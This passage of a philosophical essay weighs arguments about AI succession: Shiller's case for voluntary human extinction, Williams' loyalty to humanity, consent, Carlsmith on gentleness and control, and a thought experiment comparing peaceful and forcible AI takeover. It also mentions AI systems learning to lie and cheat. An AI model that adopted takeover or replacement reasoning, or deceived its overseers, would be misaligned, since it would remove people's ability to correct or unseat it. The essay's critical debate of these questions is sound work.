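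Consciousness is even harder to check, because people don't agree on what produces it. Asking a language model doesn't help much, since it has learned from millions of human descriptions of experience and could produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them, but it isn't clear an artificial mind would need them.

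Christiano warned that companies would soon be able to make AI systems that were very good at attracting sympathy. People might then feel sorry for an automated PepsiCo, and anyone who doubted that it deserved sympathy would look like a monster. He also recognised the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that do deserve sympathy.

It should be easier to tell whether AI systems carry on human interests than whether they are conscious, because people could read the systems' books and watch what they preserved. It should be easier still to tell whether the systems came to power fairly, because that depends largely on public events, such as whether people agreed, whether anyone threatened them, and whether they could change their minds. An AI could manipulate this evidence too, but people wouldn't need a theory of consciousness to judge it.

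### Shiller's argument for replacement

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that humans should arrange their own extinction to make room for better beings. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to make them without our vices and ailments.
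3. If we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those beings are.
4. The resources that support humans could support better lives if artificial beings had them.
5. Humanity could die out at a comparatively small cost to the people then alive.
6. So, once we can make such beings, we should let humanity die out and give them its resources.

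Shiller doesn't want anyone to use force, commit suicide, or stop people from having children. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial beings for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, and calls it only the "good and decent" thing to do.

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. The second may have seemed a safer assumption in 2017 than it does now. He reasoned that evolution gave us cruelty, bias and bad joints because they helped our ancestors or didn't matter enough to be selected against, and that designers needn't copy them. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher Eric Dietrich had already proposed better machines as a remedy for human wickedness because he doubted that education could overcome our evolved psychology. But some AI systems have since learned to lie and cheat,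 and developers have found this hard to prevent.

The argument for the third premise starts with climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by overheating the planet. But our choices about energy also affect who meets whom and which children they have. The people who suffer from the heat might never have existed if we had chosen differently, so we can't say that we made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If our choice is still wrong, it seems to be because we picked a future with worse lives over one with better lives. Shiller sees no good way to accept that we have reason to avoid worse futures while denying that we have any reason to seek better ones.

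This is a good argument for caring how well future beings live, whoever they are. But it permits replacement only if the harm to us is small, and the fifth premise is based on too narrow an idea of harm. People work for their grandchildren, their languages, their religions and their towns. Someone who lives comfortably while all of these come to an end has still lost something. Shiller considers such attachments a bias, like a preference for one's own sex or race.

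He also answers three objections. If hardship makes life more valuable, designers can give artificial beings the right amount of it. Even if medicine could perfect humans, creating artificial beings from scratch would probably be easier, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If variety is valuable, artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and a small number of humans could remain.

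That last concession weakens the case for extinction, because if a small human population is acceptable, the argument supports only having fewer people. Successors that could leave the Earth would also lose little by keeping people, since they could let us have all the sunlight that reaches our planet, which is about one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

Voluntary extinction would also be hard to achieve, because natural selection works against it. Suppose that 99 per cent of people stopped having children and the other 1 per cent had enough to replace themselves. A little over a century later there would still be about 80 million people, nearly all of them from families that had kept having children. Even a small group's refusal prevents extinction unless someone uses the force that Shiller rules out.

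Shiller accepts that a reader might take his conclusion as proof that one of his assumptions is false. He thinks the most natural ones for a sceptic to deny are that we can create and recognise artificial minds, that something could replace what is valuable in us, and that we owe much to future generations.

### Williams and the superior aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could favour humans without making a mistake. Critics such as Peter Singer call this preference "speciesism" because it seems to treat a biological category as morally important, as racism and sexism do. Williams replied in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, which Grau (2016) explains and defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?*.

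Like Samuel, Williams denied that anything matters from the point of view of the universe. He thought it was enough that "human beings matter more to us". A critic who says that what counts is rationality or the ability to suffer, rather than being human, has to explain why. If the critic answers that we value those qualities, the same is true of being human. If the critic answers that those qualities are "simply better", they are again assuming that things can matter from the universe's point of view.

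Some philosophers appeal to an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering impartially. Williams replied that such an observer would find the world unbearable and want to destroy the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu objected that he had imagined an observer who felt only the suffering. One who also felt the pleasures might want the planet to continue.

Williams then imagined aliens who are cleverer and better than we are. They conclude that removing our prejudices, or removing us, would improve the universe. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) recounts that Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?" He suspected that people who valued only rationality or happiness would have to join the aliens, because they would see any wish to resist as one more selfish prejudice. Everyone else could resist out of loyalty to their own species, much as a people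 may resist a conqueror who wants to absorb it.

Savulescu's main complaint is that a racist could say the same, dropping any false theories about intelligence and simply announcing that white people matter more to him. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that racists usually do offer such theories, whereas "it's a human being" seems to need no further support. This is true, but it doesn't help much against a racist who gives no reasons.

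A more helpful test of a loyalty is what it permits. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's kidney because her child needs one. People have usually used racism to justify taking things from others. Loyalty to humanity could justify declining to be replaced without justifying cruelty to conscious machines. Williams himself was well aware that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and Grau finds the case against factory farming "utterly convincing".

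A set of university teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, contains another good objection, which is that someone who denies that humans are more important needn't take the universe's point of view either. Singer is human, and concern for all suffering is a human value. Williams therefore doesn't refute Singer, but he does show that Singer's view has no higher authority than loyalty to humanity, and that people who feel this loyalty needn't give it up merely because a better species has appeared.

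The AI researcher Nina Panickssery makes a similar case in *Why I am not a successionist*. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her family so that smarter, kinder, happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity. She would accept gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as when apes slowly became human. She compares the kind of replacement she rejects to a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become wise and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

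Panickssery says this preference is part of her biology. One reader answered that he also has an inborn desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that being inborn doesn't justify a preference. But wanting your family to continue doesn't require you to hurt anyone, so there is much less reason to suppress it.

### Rights and consent

Someone can be loyal to living people without being loyal to the species. If people stopped having children, everyone alive could live out a full life and the species would still end. Someone who cares only about living people might not mind this, as long as nobody forced it on them.

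Replacing living people is different from choosing which people will exist. A couple may decide to wait a few years before having a child because they could then give it a better life. Once they have a child, they may not exchange it for a happier one, because the existing child has claims on them that a merely possible child doesn't. Shiller's third premise is about choosing which people will exist, so it can't justify taking anything from people who are already here, and he doesn't use it that way.

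Living people could agree to give way, but it's hard to say what would count as agreement. Eight billion people will never be unanimous. A majority can change a country's taxes, but it can't consent to the minority's sterilisation or bind their grandchildren for ever. The agreement would also have to be informed, but people would be getting most of their information about AI from AI.

An article from Forethought argues that this may not matter enough to rule out a handover. It says that, on several plausible views, a decision-making system is desirable because it makes good decisions, not because everyone took part. The decisions could affect billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans. The article also suggests a compromise in which humans keep the resources near them and stay involved in the decisions they care about most.

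That compromise is attractive because it would leave people a home without giving them control of the galaxy. But the argument from good decisions has an unhappy history. John Stuart Mill, who spent most of his career at the East India Company, defended despotism over peoples he considered backward, provided the rulers aimed to improve them. The rulers also judged whether they were succeeding. A truly wise AI government would have a stronger case than the Company did, but its subjects would still need some way to remove it if they had misjudged it.

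### Carlsmith on gentleness and control

In a series of essays in 2024, Joe Carlsmith looked for alternatives to either giving way or refusing, and for other ways to live with AIs whose values differ from ours. He discussed the essays in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

In the first essay, Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and approached them with love. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith admires something in Treadwell's gentleness and thinks we may owe a similar gentleness to AIs, which could be new kinds of minds. But gentleness didn't protect Treadwell, and an AI may be no more like us than the bear was.

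The opposite mistake is to trust nothing we don't control. A common argument for alignment is that even a small error in an AI's values could make the future worthless once the AI pursued them with enormous power. Carlsmith points out that other people's values also differ from yours. If small differences are so disastrous, you and your neighbours have reason to fear each other's control of the future. Everyone would then want to seize power first, which is what we fear from AI.

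His alternative draws on the ordinary rules by which people with different religions share a country. They don't kill or rob one another, they respect one another's boundaries, and they cooperate where they can. He wants humans to be "nicer than Clippy", the imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, and to differ from it in how they treat others as well as in what they want. These rules don't require humans to surrender, because an AI that kills people or takes their property has broken them, and people may defend themselves.

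Barnett's proposal to bring AIs into the legal system seems the most sensible approach, but legal rules work best among people with roughly equal powers, and AIs could multiply much faster than we can. If 80 billion AIs had the vote, eight billion humans would cast only 9 per cent of the votes. AIs could therefore displace humans without anyone breaking a law, unless the law limited copying or reserved some decisions for humans.

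Caution could also wrong the AIs. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them safe while treating them well. Developers test an AI by deceiving it, watch everything it does, and rewrite its values if they dislike them, which would be a serious crime if done to a person. The simplest solution is to avoid building AIs that deserve moral consideration until we know how to treat them, though a company might build one without realising it.

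### One takeover, done in two ways

Suppose AIs are conscious, happy and kind, and everyone somehow knows this. In one version, they come to power peacefully. Nobody manipulates the elections, and over a century voters give the AIs one public office after another because they do the work well. Eventually people give up their last veto. Humans live comfortably, have few children and decide nothing important.

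In the other version, the same AIs disable every army in one night. A few thousand people die trying to stop them. Afterwards the AIs govern just as well as in the peaceful version, and human life is just as comfortable. Here is how the different views seem to apply:

| View | Peaceful takeover | Takeover by force |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | Welcome, if it leads to better lives at little cost to living people | Not justified, because he rules out force |
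| Faggella | A success, if the AIs also keep developing | Perhaps still a success, because his two criteria concern only what the AIs are like |
| Christiano | Perhaps a good successor, but people gave up their options too soon | Perhaps the same use of the stars, but the AIs broke the golden rule, which he finds compelling |
| Williams | People may refuse out of loyalty, however good the AIs are | People may resist for the same reason |
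| Panickssery | Unwelcome if AIs replace our descendants, even gently | Unwelcome, and worse |
| Consent | Acceptable only if people can take power back | Wrong, however well the AIs govern |
| Carlsmith | Compatible with sharing the world, if the AIs go on respecting people's boundaries | An attack, which people may resist |

The two versions have almost the same outcome, so someone who judges only by the final result can object to the force only because of the few thousand deaths. If the AIs used force without killing anyone, that objection would disappear, but most people would still object to the force, even if they liked the result.

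In real life nobody would know in advance that the AIs were kind, and the use of force would be evidence that they weren't. Kind AIs that expected to win people's agreement could usually wait for it.

The peaceful version has problems too, because the voters who gave up the last veto also gave it up for people not yet born, who might want it back. If the AIs returned power whenever people asked, humans would still have the final say and wouldn't have been displaced. If the AIs refused, they would from then on rule without consent, like the AIs that took over by force.

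An emergency might justify some force. If a nuclear war were about to begin, kind AIs might be right to disable the missiles without asking anyone, but that wouldn't entitle them to stay in charge afterward.
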